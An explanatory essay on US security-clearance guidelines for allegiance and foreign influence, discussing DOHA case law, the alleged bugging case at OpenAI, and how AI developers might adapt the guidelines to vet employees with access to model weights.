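# US security clearance guidelines on allegiance and foreign ties as a model for AI developers

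## How US clearances are decided and why AI developers are interested

A security clearance is a decision by the US government that a person is eligible for access to classified information. Officials make it by comparing the findings of an investigation of the person with thirteen written guidelines, the first three of which cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and foreign preference. The private companies that train the most capable AI models, known as AI developers or labs, also hold secrets that rivals and foreign governments want, and must decide which employees can have access to them. The clearance guidelines are an obvious thing for labs to study because they are public and detailed, and the government has applied some version of them for almost thirty years.

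### One applicant, from sponsor to monitoring

People cannot apply for a US security clearance on their own. A government agency, or a contractor working for one, has to sponsor them for a job that requires a clearance, and they normally have to be US citizens. They then fill in a long questionnaire, for many years Standard Form 86, which covers their past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts and travel, debts, drug use and police record. Knowingly giving a false answer is a federal crime.

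Investigators, usually from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, check an applicant's answers against police, court and credit records. They may also interview her and people who know her. Some agencies add a polygraph or a medical or psychological examination, according to *Security Clearance Guidelines in Brief* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026), a guide for applicants from the research organisation RAND.

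The file then goes to an adjudicator, the trained official who applies the guidelines to the facts. If it shows unpaid credit-card debts from a year when the engineer was out of work, the adjudicator weighs them along with all other reliable information about her, good and bad. Officials call this the whole-person concept, and it includes nine factors, such as how serious and how recent the conduct was. The adjudicator may approve her only if access is "clearly consistent" with the interests of the United States, and any doubt counts against her.

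An applicant who is denied a clearance can contest the decision. The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA) hears these cases for employees of contractors and publishes its decisions. If she is granted a clearance, the agency records it in a government database and the checks continue. Under continuous vetting, automated searches look for new arrests, debts and other warning signs, and she has to report certain foreign travel and contacts. When something worrying comes up, an adjudicator reviews her case again and considers, among other things, whether she reported the matter voluntarily and answered questions truthfully.

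### Thirteen guidelines in one form

The guidelines run from A to M:

- A: Allegiance to the United States
- B: Foreign Influence
- C: Foreign Preference
- D: Sexual Behavior
- E: Personal Conduct
- F: Financial Considerations
- G: Alcohol Consumption
- H: Drug Involvement and Substance Misuse
- I: Psychological Conditions
- J: Criminal Conduct
- K: Handling Protected Information
- L: Outside Activities
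- M: Use of Information Technology

Each guideline begins with the concern, which explains why this part of a person's life matters to security. It then lists disqualifying conditions, which are facts that could justify refusing a clearance, followed by mitigating conditions, which are facts that can reduce or remove the concern.

The engineer's debts fall under Guideline F. Walsh and colleagues summarize the concern as being that a person's handling of money may show poor judgment or unreliability, or leave that person open to coercion. Disqualifying conditions include unpaid debts, unfiled taxes, gambling problems and wealth that the person's known income cannot explain. Mitigating conditions include money trouble caused by something outside the person's control, such as a lost job, and efforts to pay the money back. The engineer meets conditions on both lists, so neither list settles her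 case.

Apart from a few bars that Congress has written into law, no disqualifying condition automatically leads to refusal. The guidelines list these conditions as ones that "could raise a security concern and may be disqualifying". Concerns under a single guideline can still be enough for a refusal if the adjudicator finds them serious and the mitigation weak.

Guidelines B and C are entirely about foreign ties. Guideline L is partly about them, since work for a foreign government or organisation can count against an applicant. Most of the remaining guidelines deal with weaknesses that have nothing to do with nationality. Guidelines K and M are probably the closest to daily work in a lab, since they cover conduct such as sharing protected information with the wrong people, storing it on unauthorised devices and getting into systems without permission.

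### Who issues the guidelines and whom they bind

The current text is the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), better known as Security Executive Agent Directive 4, or SEAD 4. The Director of National Intelligence serves as the Security Executive Agent, who sets clearance policy for the whole executive branch. James Clapper, then the director, signed the directive on December 10, 2016, and it took effect on June 8, 2017.

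SEAD 4, the current set of guidelines, had two predecessors. A 1995 executive order called for common guidelines across the government. President Clinton approved the first set in 1997, and the government published it in 1998 in the Code of Federal Regulations (Title 32, Part 147). The White House issued a revision in December 2005. SEAD 4 replaced all earlier criteria, but Part 147 still carries the 1998 wording, which adjudicators no longer use.

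The 2017 guidelines kept the same basic design, but how much changed is open to some argument. The Department of Energy described the differences as insubstantial when it adopted the new text for its own clearances in *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter* (2017). There were still thirteen criteria, with some conditions added and others removed, and the department did not expect the two versions to produce different decisions. But it had a reason to play the changes down, because it was also explaining why it had skipped the usual public comment period.

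Who the directive covers matters more for AI developers. SEAD 4 binds the executive agencies that decide on clearances. The people they judge under it include civil servants, military personnel, contractors, subcontractors, consultants, licensees and grantees. It does not cover the President, the Vice President, members of Congress, Supreme Court justices or federal judges appointed by the President. The guidelines apply to an employee of a private company only if the work involves classified information or a "sensitive position". A sensitive position is any post, in or in support of an agency, whose holder could do material harm to national security, even without access to classified information.

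A lab that runs a classified project for the Pentagon will therefore have some staff who have gone through the whole clearance process. Other employees may be able to copy the company's best model without having gone through any of it, because the model is unclassified company property. No agency has to vet those employees, and the company has no right to ask one to.

A job counts as a sensitive position because of the damage a person could do in it, regardless of what that person is allowed to read. This idea is relevant to AI developers because some of the worst things an employee could do to an AI system involve no secrets.

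### What an AI developer has to protect

An AI developer's most valuable single asset is usually its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who steals a copy can run the model without paying to train it and without the developer's monitoring or usage restrictions.

Training methods are harder to secure because employees can remember much of what they know about them. These methods include the code, the choice and preparation of data, and the results of experiments, including failed ones, from which a competitor could learn what not to try. Unreleased models are also a concern because the developer may not have finished testing them, and even a description of their capabilities has some value to a competitor.

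How well labs guard all this is disputed, at least at OpenAI. Five people familiar with its practices, quoted in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), said staff had complained about security since before the company launched ChatGPT in 2022. They said OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The tangled code may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now sift through it. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one does not contain the model weights. One of the sources said that in August 2026 a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on its security infrastructure.

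An insider can do harm in several ways, most obviously by theft. In March 2024 the Justice Department charged Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, with stealing more than 500 confidential files containing AI trade secrets while secretly working for companies based in China. An employee may also leak information to a journalist, a competitor or the public, perhaps out of conviction and with no foreign party involved. Someone with the right access could also sabotage a model by altering training data, code or safety tests so that the model behaves differently from how its developer intended.

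Guidelines A, B and C address only part of this. They might identify an employee who is secretly paid by a foreign sponsor, but they would be of little use against one who takes files to start a company in California or leaks out of anger at management.

### The recording device at OpenAI

A case at OpenAI brought the subject to wide attention. On October 9, 2026, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who had worked there as an engineer since July 2025. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room in San Francisco.

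Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) outlines the complaint. On about September 30, OpenAI staff found a recorder plugged into a USB port on the back of a television. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper and encrypted its contents, and the company determined that it had been there for about two days. Security cameras had filmed Alfozan on several dates near the room, which he was not authorized to enter. Prosecutors say that he went in on October 5 and looked behind the television. The same day, security staff opened a bag he had left in another room and found his wallet, his identity card and a second, similar recorder.

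Company leaders met government officials and other executives in the conference room, and prosecutors say they discussed proprietary research and strategy there (ABC News, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly*). OpenAI dismissed Alfozan and said it had no indication that data had left the company (Waje, 2026, *OpenAI employee arrested for planting recording device at office*).

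Alfozan faces one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries a maximum of five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. He pleaded not guilty on November 6, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026).

The two sides disagree about the foreign link. Prosecutors say that Alfozan was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who repeatedly tried to recruit him for a new AI venture in Saudi Arabia. They say he replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock had vested. According to a court filing, he also used an internal AI tool to search for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers.

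Alfozan, his wife and their newborn son had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for October 12. His wife and son left without him soon after the arrest, on a flight that prosecutors say a Saudi military official booked. The defence says the official is an in-law of the wife and that she left because of her visa. It also says the couple bought the original tickets more than two weeks before the alleged bugging, to spend his paternity leave with family. His lawyers say he has lived in the United States for 15 years, has been a permanent resident since 2020 and had a citizenship interview coming up.

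The court has changed its mind about the risk of releasing Alfozan. On October 19 Judge Alex Tse held him without bail as a flight risk, and was troubled by a letter from the Saudi consulate offering to pay any bail. On November 24 Tse released him on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors answered that their investigation was not over, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026). So far they have charged him with bugging a room, and they have not said why he wanted the recordings.

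Even so, the case is useful to compare with the clearance system. A clearance questionnaire is designed to reveal ties such as a foreign patron with a job to offer, relatives abroad and foreign bank accounts. But Alfozan would not normally have reached the questionnaire, because he was not a citizen. A lab that wants to ask such questions would have to ask them of non-citizens, whom the clearance system normally excludes at the start. The evidence that led to his arrest came from a room search, security cameras and an unattended bag, none of which depends on vetting.

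Any company could give SEAD 4 to its security staff, but the guidelines are only one part of the clearance system. The engineer at the defence contractor risked a criminal penalty if she lied, and investigators could check her answers against official records. She could appeal outside her own company, and the checks continued for as long as she kept her clearance. Some proposals already call for using the guidelines inside labs, and their value depends on which parts of the clearance system work without government backing.

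## Allegiance: disloyal acts, sympathies and lawful opinion

Guideline A covers allegiance to the United States. Most of it is about spying, sabotage and political violence, including violence by Americans who regard themselves as patriots, and very little of it concerns foreign countries. An AI developer adapting it would have to decide how far an employee's sympathies should count against her. It would also have to choose a different object of allegiance, because many of its staff may not be American.

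### The 2017 text

Under SEAD 4, any reason to suspect a person's allegiance to the United States casts doubt on their willingness to safeguard classified or sensitive information. The directive says there is "no positive test for allegiance", only negative indicators. These are taking part in or supporting acts against the United States, placing another country's welfare or interests above those of the United States, and breaking the law in a way that harms stated US interests.

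This fits awkwardly with the introduction to the guidelines, which requires everyone with a clearance to be "unquestionably loyal". No applicant can prove that, so in practice she passes if the investigation finds no sign of disloyalty or if she can explain the signs it finds. Under a 1960 executive order, refusing a clearance to a contractor's employee is "in no sense" a finding about that person's loyalty, so the government can refuse someone over doubts about allegiance while officially taking no view on whether that person is loyal.

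Guideline A has three disqualifying conditions:

- (a) involvement in, support of, training for or advocacy of sabotage, espionage, treason, terrorism or sedition (stirring up revolt) against the United States
- (b) association or sympathy with people who are attempting or committing any of those acts
- (c) association or sympathy with people or organisations that advocate, threaten or use force, or use other illegal or unconstitutional means, for certain ends: to overthrow or influence federal, state or local government, to stop officials doing their jobs, to take revenge for perceived wrongs by government, or to prevent others from exercising their rights

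Trying to influence the government is ordinary politics, and under condition (c) it becomes a security matter only when it involves force or lawbreaking. Henderson (2019), a writer on clearances, explains that the Constitution protects criticism of the government. It also protects abstract talk of overthrowing the government by force, unless the speaker is trying to incite imminent unlawful action.

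The four mitigating conditions mostly fit people who were associated with someone else's wrongdoing. The first applies to a person who was unaware of the unlawful aims and cut ties on learning of them. The second covers involvement that was humanitarian and legal, and the third covers brief involvement due to curiosity or academic interest. The fourth covers involvement so unusual or so long ago that it is unlikely to recur and casts no doubt on the person now.

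Henderson notes that the words about placing another country's interests first were new in 2017 and thinks they belong in Guideline C. But the idea goes back to the loyalty programmes of the early Cold War.

### Loyalty boards and a shipyard machinist

In March 1947 President Truman's *Executive Order 9835* required a loyalty investigation of everyone entering civilian work in the executive branch. Investigators had to consult police files, schools, former employers and the files of the House Committee on Un-American Activities, which hunted for Communists. An agency could dismiss an employee if it had reasonable grounds to believe he was disloyal. He had a right to written charges, a lawyer and a hearing before a loyalty board, but investigators could withhold informants' names from the agency judging him.

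In 1947, the boards considered evidence of sabotage, espionage, treason, sedition, and acting for another government in preference to the United States, all of which would be familiar to an adjudicator today. But they could also consider "sympathetic association" with any group that the Attorney General had designated as totalitarian, fascist, communist or subversive. An employee could therefore come under suspicion because of how a group was labeled, even if no one had shown that he had done anything for it.

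Truman (1951), in *Executive Order 10241*, then made dismissal easier. An agency now needed only a "reasonable doubt" about the person's loyalty.

President Eisenhower replaced the programme in 1953. The White House order *Security Requirements for Government Employment* set the test of whether employing someone was "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security", which is close to the test adjudicators still apply. This shifted attention from disloyalty to risk. The new criteria covered drinking, drug addiction, mental illness, exposure to blackmail and what the order called "sexual perversion". They also kept sympathetic association as a criterion and extended it to anarchists and revolutionists. The order also included the idea of a sensitive position, which SEAD 4 still uses. The government did not revoke the order until January 2017, as the Department of Energy noted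 when it removed the order from its own rules.

The main judicial limit on this way of thinking came from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Robel* (1967). Robel, a machinist and member of the Communist Party, had worked at a Seattle shipyard for more than ten years, apparently without incident and without hiding his membership. A 1950 law made it a crime for members of certain Communist organisations to work in a "defense facility", and in 1962 the Secretary of Defense designated the yard as one. Robel stayed in his job, and prosecutors charged him with a crime that carried up to five years in prison.

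The Court struck down that part of the law because it established "guilt by association alone". The provision applied to party members whether or not they were active, knew of the party's unlawful aims or agreed with them. It also applied to people whose jobs gave them no real chance to do harm. But Congress could still keep would-be saboteurs out of sensitive positions, and the government could deny its secrets to people who would use them to harm the country. The Court did not rule on the clearance rules for contractors, which were not at issue in the case.

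### How far opinion still counts

Condition (a) of Guideline A is almost entirely about conduct rather than opinion, although it includes "advocacy", which is a kind of speech. Conditions (b) and (c) are harder to describe that way. The 1947 order counted *knowing* association with spies and the 1953 order counted *sympathetic* association, but today's wording is "association or sympathy", so either is enough. The conditions can therefore cover someone who spends time with an extremist but dislikes his politics, as well as someone who admires an extremist she has never met.

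In *Robel*, the Court treated a member's ignorance of a group's aims as a reason to strike down the ban. Under Guideline A, ignorance is only a mitigating condition, which the applicant must establish, and it helps her only if she also cut ties. No mitigating condition specifically covers a member who knows about a group's unlawful aims and rejects them. The questions on the application form are narrower than the guideline, covering knowing membership of organisations dedicated to violent overthrow, and membership of a group that uses violence against others' rights "with the specific intent to further such action".

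Those questions appear in one of the rare Guideline A cases to reach DOHA. Murphy (2019), in *ISCR Case No. 16-03256*, judged a defence contractor's employee who had been an officer and director of a white supremacist group. In 1994 the man had spray-painted racist slogans on a Black church. In 2000 he put off joining the group until after an interview with a government investigator, so that he could truthfully say he did not belong to any group. He testified that the group expelled members for even discussing illegal activity. Murphy found that the government had not established a concern under Guideline A, but refused the clearance under Guideline E, which covers personal conduct. ClearanceJobs' *A Rare Allegiance Issue Security Clearance Appeal* attributes the refusal to the man's criminal history and his racist views. If that is right, his opinions contributed to the refusal under Guideline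 E even though they were not enough to establish a concern under Guideline A.

The other case was much milder. In *ISCR Case No. 22-00849*, Loughran (2023) judged a contractor who had put two stickers from eBay on his car. One showed the symbol of the Three Percenters, a name that some militias use. The other was for QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a cabal of Satan-worshipping paedophiles. He had also read QAnon pages on a government computer and emailed QAnon material to three federal employees. Military criminal investigators did not consider him a threat, but his local US commander still barred him from American bases in the country where he lived. He lost his job and, by his own estimate, about $100,000.

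Loughran did not believe the man had ever meant to support violence. He still held that conditions (b) and (c) applied, because QAnon had brought the man into association with people who did mean to support it. He then found the concern mitigated and granted the clearance, more than two and a half years after the suspension. Guideline A's disqualifying conditions were therefore found to apply to the man with the stickers but not to the officer of the white supremacist group. Both results seem sensible, but they depended more on the judges and the other guidelines than on the wording of Guideline A.

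Investigators' questions can also bring opinion into a case. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Notification of Concerns Regarding the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Practices and Procedures* (2026) describes an inquiry into an FBI employee who had entered a restricted area near the Capitol on January 6, 2021. Interviewers prepared questions for his colleagues, including whether he had voiced support for President Trump or objected to Covid-19 vaccination. In other inquiries, investigators asked or prepared questions about religion and whether someone had read *Mein Kampf*.

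An internal FBI review of 1,216 such investigations flagged 22, under 2 percent, in which interviewers may have asked questions unrelated to the guidelines. The inspector general found no evidence that the practice was routine, but many of the flagged investigations had started from concerns under Guideline A or Guideline E. According to the inspector general, if an employee allegedly committed a crime at a rally, investigators may ask about other rallies where people committed crimes, but asking generally which rallies he attends may intrude on his rights for no good reason.

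Mistakes about allegiance can take years to correct. The FBI suspended Marcus Allen, a staff operations specialist, in February 2022, citing his "allegiance to the United States". It was concerned about how his views of the Capitol attack affected his work, according to AP's *Security clearance is restored for ex-FBI employee who testified on politicization claims*. The bureau later accepted that the concerns were mitigated and restored his clearance, and he received 27 months of back pay, according to Grayer's *FBI reinstates security clearance for former employee*. Courts rarely offer a faster remedy, because Supreme Court precedent limits their review of clearance decisions. A federal appeals court applied that limit again in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker's Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026).

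### Allegiance to whom?

*Robel* does not bind a private company, because the First Amendment restrains only the government, though some state laws protect employees' political activity. A company therefore has more freedom than an agency to punish people for their opinions, and so more need to write its own limits. Most of those limits will depend on what the company chooses as the object of allegiance in place of the United States.

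If an AI developer kept the guideline's reference to the United States, most of its foreign employees would fail the test by definition, so the test would not help it work out which of them would steal. A Canadian researcher in a London office owes the United States no allegiance and does nothing wrong if she cares more about Canada. Yet the words added in 2017 would make her suspect, along with almost every other patriotic foreigner on the staff. The case for keeping the reference is that foreign governments are among the likeliest thieves of model weights, and that sharing the government's standard might make it easier for the developer to work with the government.

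AI developers can deal with foreign risk without asking about allegiance. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes that labs vet people according to what they can access and the risk that they will pass it on. It points out that even under US arms-export rules, nationality alone does not always bar a person from controlled technical data.

Loyalty to the company is too broad a test, because a company's interests include its share price, its reputation and its freedom from regulation. An employee can act against these interests by looking for another job, complaining about management or talking to a regulator, none of which puts the model weights at risk. The test would, however, treat Canadian and American employees alike, and employees already accept some duties to their employer. A company also knows its own interests better than it knows the national interest.

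This version fails most clearly with whistleblowing. Supporters of the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, quoted in the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Inside AI #16*, say that staff need a safe way to report dangers, including foreign adversaries stealing AI technology. The OpenAI staff who complained for years about weak security may have looked disloyal to some managers, but they were asking the company to protect its secrets better. A company that tested for loyalty could remove the people who care most about security.

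That leaves a duty to protect what the company entrusts to its employees. The clearance system already includes a similar duty. Truman's order referred to each government employee's "trusteeship" over the democratic processes, and DOHA judges describe access to secrets as a fiduciary relationship, in which a person must look after something on another's behalf. Loughran's decision uses that phrase. Guideline A treats allegiance as evidence of whether someone will safeguard information, so a lab could leave out allegiance and ask directly whether an employee will safeguard information.

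The concern might then be any good reason to doubt that an employee will protect the company's models, code, data and confidential information from theft, unauthorised release and tampering. Disqualifying conditions would include committing or attempting any of these acts, or knowingly helping someone else to commit them, at this company or another. The list needs to include tampering because a saboteur may never take a file. The company should also state that lawful reports to regulators or other proper authorities do not breach the duty to protect these assets. Otherwise managers could use that duty to reintroduce a test of loyalty to the company.

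This version has weaknesses too. It is based mostly on past conduct, so it would not catch a recruit with a clean record sent by a foreign intelligence service. It also does not settle what an employee in a foreign office should do if her own government orders her to hand something over, which a country test at least would. The company decides what counts as confidential, and it has an incentive to include embarrassing facts along with valuable ones. Even so, it is the only one of the three that foreign employees and critics of the company can meet as fully as anyone else.

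### Four invented employees

The first employee argues in public that AI companies should release their model weights for anyone to download, though her employer keeps its weights secret. She raises no concern under the duty to protect, because she wants the company to change its policy and has not tried to override it herself. Her view is also respectable in the industry. In July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", whose signatories included Meta and Microsoft, according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). A company that tested for loyalty might well hold her campaign against her. A security team should take an interest only if she did something more, such as seeking access to weights that her work did not require or urging colleagues to release them without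 permission.

A second employee signs a petition to pause AI development. A petition is a lawful way to change a policy and puts none of the company's property at risk. On a strict test of loyalty to the company, he would do worse than someone who only criticises it, because he is asking it to stop its main business. Security staff should still not ask him which other petitions he has signed, for much the same reason that the FBI should not ask about rallies in general. If he corrupted a training run to bring about the pause himself, that would be sabotage, and his motive would not excuse it.

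The third helped a friend copy confidential files from a company where they had both worked. Hers is the most serious of the four cases, although she has expressed no opinions at all. The other two tests fit her case poorly. She did not betray her present employer, which may even have gained from the files, and she did not obviously put another country first unless a foreign party was involved. Her conduct is directly relevant under the duty to protect, because she has already helped someone take what an employer had entrusted to them.

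She should still have a chance to answer. The mitigating conditions in Guideline A suggest asking whether she knew the files were confidential, how long ago it happened, and what she did when she found out. A former employer's accusation is not proof, because companies also make such accusations to discourage staff from leaving. If the conduct was recent and as bad as it looks, the company should keep her away from weights and unreleased models, though it may have other work she can safely do.

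The fourth employee took nothing and helped nobody, but he posts online that the person who stole those files was a hero. Guideline A comes close to covering him. Sean Bigley, a lawyer who used to represent clearance holders, considered on ClearanceJobs whether someone could lose a clearance for praising Edward Snowden, who leaked secret files from the National Security Agency. Bigley thought the government could make a case for it, because "sympathy" is among the disqualifying conditions, but that the law was unsettled. The text is a little narrower than this suggests, because condition (b) covers sympathy with people who "are committing" the acts, and praise usually comes afterwards.

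A lab that copied the government's rule on doubt would probably take away his access. There is a reasonable argument for doing so, because the lab cannot recall stolen model weights and his post concerns a duty it relies on him to keep. But the post is weak evidence of what he would do himself, since people often admire lawbreaking they would never attempt. If he loses his job over it, his colleagues will learn to hide such thoughts from the security team.

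The company would do better to ask him whether he would ever do the same. If he says yes or refuses to answer, the company has a good reason to keep him away from the weights. If he says he would take his objections to a manager or a regulator instead, he should keep his access. He might be lying, but colleagues who have never posted about theft might also be hiding a willingness to steal, and the company hasn't asked them.

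## Foreign influence: family, money and contacts as sources of pressure

Guideline B covers foreign influence, meaning people and property abroad that someone could use to pressure or tempt a person into giving up secrets. It applies even when nobody doubts the person's loyalty. A foreign security service that could never recruit an engineer might still threaten her mother, stop her father's pension or rescue her brother's failing business. Guideline A is mostly about what people have done and whom they support, but under Guideline B a clearance can depend on where a person's relatives live. This makes Guideline B awkward for AI developers, because many of their best researchers grew up in other countries.

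### What raises the concern and what answers it

The Security Executive Agent's 2017 guidelines treat foreign contacts and interests as a concern because they may divide a person's allegiance or leave the person open to manipulation, inducement, pressure or coercion. Adjudicators also have to consider the country involved, including whether it targets US citizens to get secrets and whether it has links to terrorism.

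Condition (a), the first of nine disqualifying conditions, is contact with a relative, friend, colleague or anyone else who is a citizen or resident of a foreign country, if that contact creates a "heightened risk" of exploitation or pressure. Video calls count as contact, just as visits do. Condition (b) covers ties that could create a conflict between a person's duty to protect information or technology and a wish to help someone abroad by sharing it. Under condition (e), sharing a home with someone can be a concern whatever that person's citizenship, so an American husband may have to explain his American wife's ties to foreign relatives.

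Condition (f) covers substantial business, financial or property interests in a foreign country or a foreign-owned business. Condition (c) is failing to report a foreign association when the rules require it. The remaining four cover more direct signs of trouble, such as unauthorised contact with a foreign intelligence service, or evidence that foreigners are trying to make the person easier to exploit. If prosecutors are right that a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit Abdulrahman Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer, a security team might have considered those approaches under the last of these conditions.

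There are six mitigating conditions:

- (a) the relationships, the country or the relatives' positions make it unlikely that the person will have to choose between them and the United States
- (b) the person's sense of obligation to the foreigner is minimal, or the person has such "deep and longstanding relationships and loyalties in the United States" that he or she would resolve any conflict in its favour
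- (c) the contact is too casual and infrequent to create much risk
- (d) the contact is on US government business or has official approval
- (e) the person has promptly followed the rules on reporting foreign contacts, requests and threats
- (f) the foreign property is too small or too routine to give anyone leverage

Applicants with close family abroad most often have to rely on condition (b). Prompt reporting under condition (e) is useful evidence that a person follows rules and would ask for help if someone threatened her. But reporting doesn't make her family abroad any safer, which limits its value when the worry is coercion.

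### From a relative abroad to a "heightened risk"

The earlier wording was blunter. In the eCFR's *Adjudicative Guidelines for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Information* (1998), the first disqualifying condition is that an immediate family member, or someone else to whom the person is close, "is a citizen of, or resident or present in, a foreign country". A sister studying in Toronto would be enough to count against an applicant, who could then mitigate the concern by showing that the sister was not a foreign agent and that no foreign power could exploit her.

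Under the current text, having a relative abroad is not enough to raise a concern, because the contact must also create a "heightened risk". Judges still cite a 2013 appeal decision for the meaning of that phrase, so the change predates 2017. *ISCR Case No. 23-02826* (Foreman, 2025) explains it as a risk greater than the normal one of having a relative who lives under a foreign government. On that reading, the sister in Toronto should usually raise no concern.

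However, Foreman also calls heightened risk "a relatively low standard", and the government needs only modest evidence to meet it. The new wording therefore helps people whose families live in countries that don't concern the US government. It does much less for someone with parents in China or Russia, because the country itself accounts for most of the heightened risk.

### How the country changes the burden

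Once the government has established a disqualifying condition, the applicant has to mitigate it, and the burden of disproving a mitigating condition never moves back to the government. Harvey (2026), in *ISCR Case No. 25-01093*, lists the facts that make coercion significantly more likely:

- the government is authoritarian
- it ignores the rule of law, including widely accepted civil liberties
- a member of the applicant's family works for it or depends on it
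- it is fighting an insurgency
- terrorism causes many deaths or much damage in the country
- it conducts intelligence operations against the United States

Judges take most of these facts from government reports, so much of the case against an applicant is about a foreign state rather than the applicant. Harvey's summary of the evidence on China covers military modernisation, hacking, a surveillance balloon and the US assessment that China wants to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030.

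DOHA's Appeal Board, which reviews the judges' decisions, counts a country as hostile if its policies consistently threaten US national security, even without any fighting. An applicant with relatives in such a country has a "very heavy burden" of persuasion.

Ties to friendlier places can also cause difficulty. The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *ISCR Case No. 22-02603* (2026) concerned a man in his mid-20s who was born in the United States and grew up in Taiwan, where his retired parents still lived. A judge granted him a clearance, but the appeal board reversed the decision, citing his regular calls and visits to his parents, his compulsory military service in Taiwan, and the judge's failure to weigh the geopolitical threat. The evidence included past attempts to export US technology illegally to Taiwan, as well as the threat from China.

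Ties to Spain caused much less trouble. *ISCR Case No. 25-00122* (Hale, 2026) granted a clearance to a Spanish-born professor whose parents live in Spain and who had advised bodies funded by the Spanish government. The government presented no evidence about Spain. Most of its material was about China, because the professor had founded two American companies with former students who were Chinese nationals. By the time of the hearing, one student had left the company they started together, and the other had cut the professor's share of the second company from 30 to 5 percent.

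### When circumstances decide the case

The case Harvey decided in July 2026 shows how little good conduct may help. The applicant was a 44-year-old mechanical engineer who came to the United States as a student in 2006 and became a citizen in 2022. He owned a home with his wife, had three American daughters and had never worked for the Chinese government. His supervisor called him one of the firm's top employees. But his parents lived in China, and he spoke to them once or twice a week, mostly about health, food and family.

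The engineer's mother had been a front-desk clerk at a local hospital. His father, a clerk in a government agency, had retired in 2007 because of disability and was in poor health after a stroke. Harvey reasoned that if the parents received a state pension or other benefits, the Chinese government could stop these to pressure their son. He acknowledged that the Chinese authorities might not know who the parents were, but under the board's precedents a relative's obscurity does not reduce the risk. Harvey refused the clearance even though he found that the engineer had strong ties to the United States.

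In *ISCR Case No. 24-02470* (2026), the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' Appeal Board reversed a clearance for a man whose wife had come from China and was now a US citizen. He spoke no Chinese and her parents spoke no English, but the board presumed that he felt some obligation to them through her. "Applicant's conduct and character are not an issue in this case," it wrote, reasoning that even someone of unimpeachable character might be tempted to put the safety of loved ones first.

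The wife had reduced her video calls with her parents from every week or two to about once a month because she feared her husband would lose his job. The board gave the reduction little weight because her feelings for her parents had not changed. Harvey cites an earlier ruling that even contact every two or three months counts as frequent, and calls to immediate family are presumed not to be casual.

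Careful reporting does not remove the risk of foreign pressure. The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *ISCR Case No. 25-00963* (2026) concerned an engineer from Russia who had brought his family to the United States in 2016 because he disliked Russian politics and wanted to live in a democracy. His mother was too old and ill to emigrate. He argued on appeal that the judge had overlooked his compliance with reporting rules. The board found that the judge had weighed the evidence properly, and it upheld the refusal of his clearance.

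A person can sell shares or resign from a board, but cannot end family ties in the same way. Hale's professor resigned from two Spanish advisory posts shortly after his hearing. In Harvey's case, the parents-in-law stopped being a problem once they had moved to the United States and become permanent residents, but the engineer's own parents were still in China.

Some applicants with family in difficult places succeed. Katauskas (2018), in *ISCR Case No. 17-03450*, decided for a woman with contacts in China. Mendez (2014), in *ISCR Case No. 14-00021*, applied earlier guidelines and found the concern mitigated for a man with in-laws and more distant contacts there. He had lived in the United States for nearly 30 years and had received a clearance soon after becoming a citizen in 1999.

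Foreman granted clearance to a linguist born in Taiwan who sent her destitute father $680 a month. The main reason was her strong ties to the United States, where she had an American husband, two children and three properties. It also helped that she described her relationship with her father as toxic. The young man who got on well with his parents in Taiwan was denied clearance, an uncomfortable result for anyone who regards family affection as a sign of good character.

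These decisions probably make the system look harsher than it is. DOHA hears only cases in which the government has already raised an objection, so its published decisions leave out people with relatives abroad who were cleared without one. But recent appeal decisions leave little room to approve applicants whose parents live in China or Russia. Such applicants can be denied because of their circumstances, even if they did nothing wrong and could not have changed the outcome.

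A serious argument for this is that threats against relatives have led people to spy before, and a government that waits for misconduct may find out only after secrets have been lost. The argument against it is that the board relies mainly on common sense and precedent, without estimating how likely the pressure is or using research on divided attachments. The approach also gives applicants a reason to play down family ties that security officers need to hear about.

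### How many people a lab would flag

No AI developer publishes figures on where its staff were born, so estimates must come from the wider field. Just Security cites a finding by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that roughly 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. It also cites the think tank MacroPolo, which found that 38 percent of researchers publishing at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences had been undergraduates in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. MacroPolo also found that 72 percent of China-educated AI researchers now work at US institutions.

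If the 70 percent held for a lab with 1,000 researchers, a literal copy of the 1998 wording would flag about 700 of them. This figure is rough, because some people who studied abroad have no family there and some Americans have foreign spouses. Still, flagging so many people would be of little use in deciding whom to watch.

The current wording would flag fewer people, but how many depends on which countries the lab considers risky. If a fifth of the 1,000 had parents in China, 200 people would face what DOHA calls a very heavy burden, and most would probably fail to meet it. Each contested case would also take time. Harvey's engineer waited more than 18 months from application to decision.

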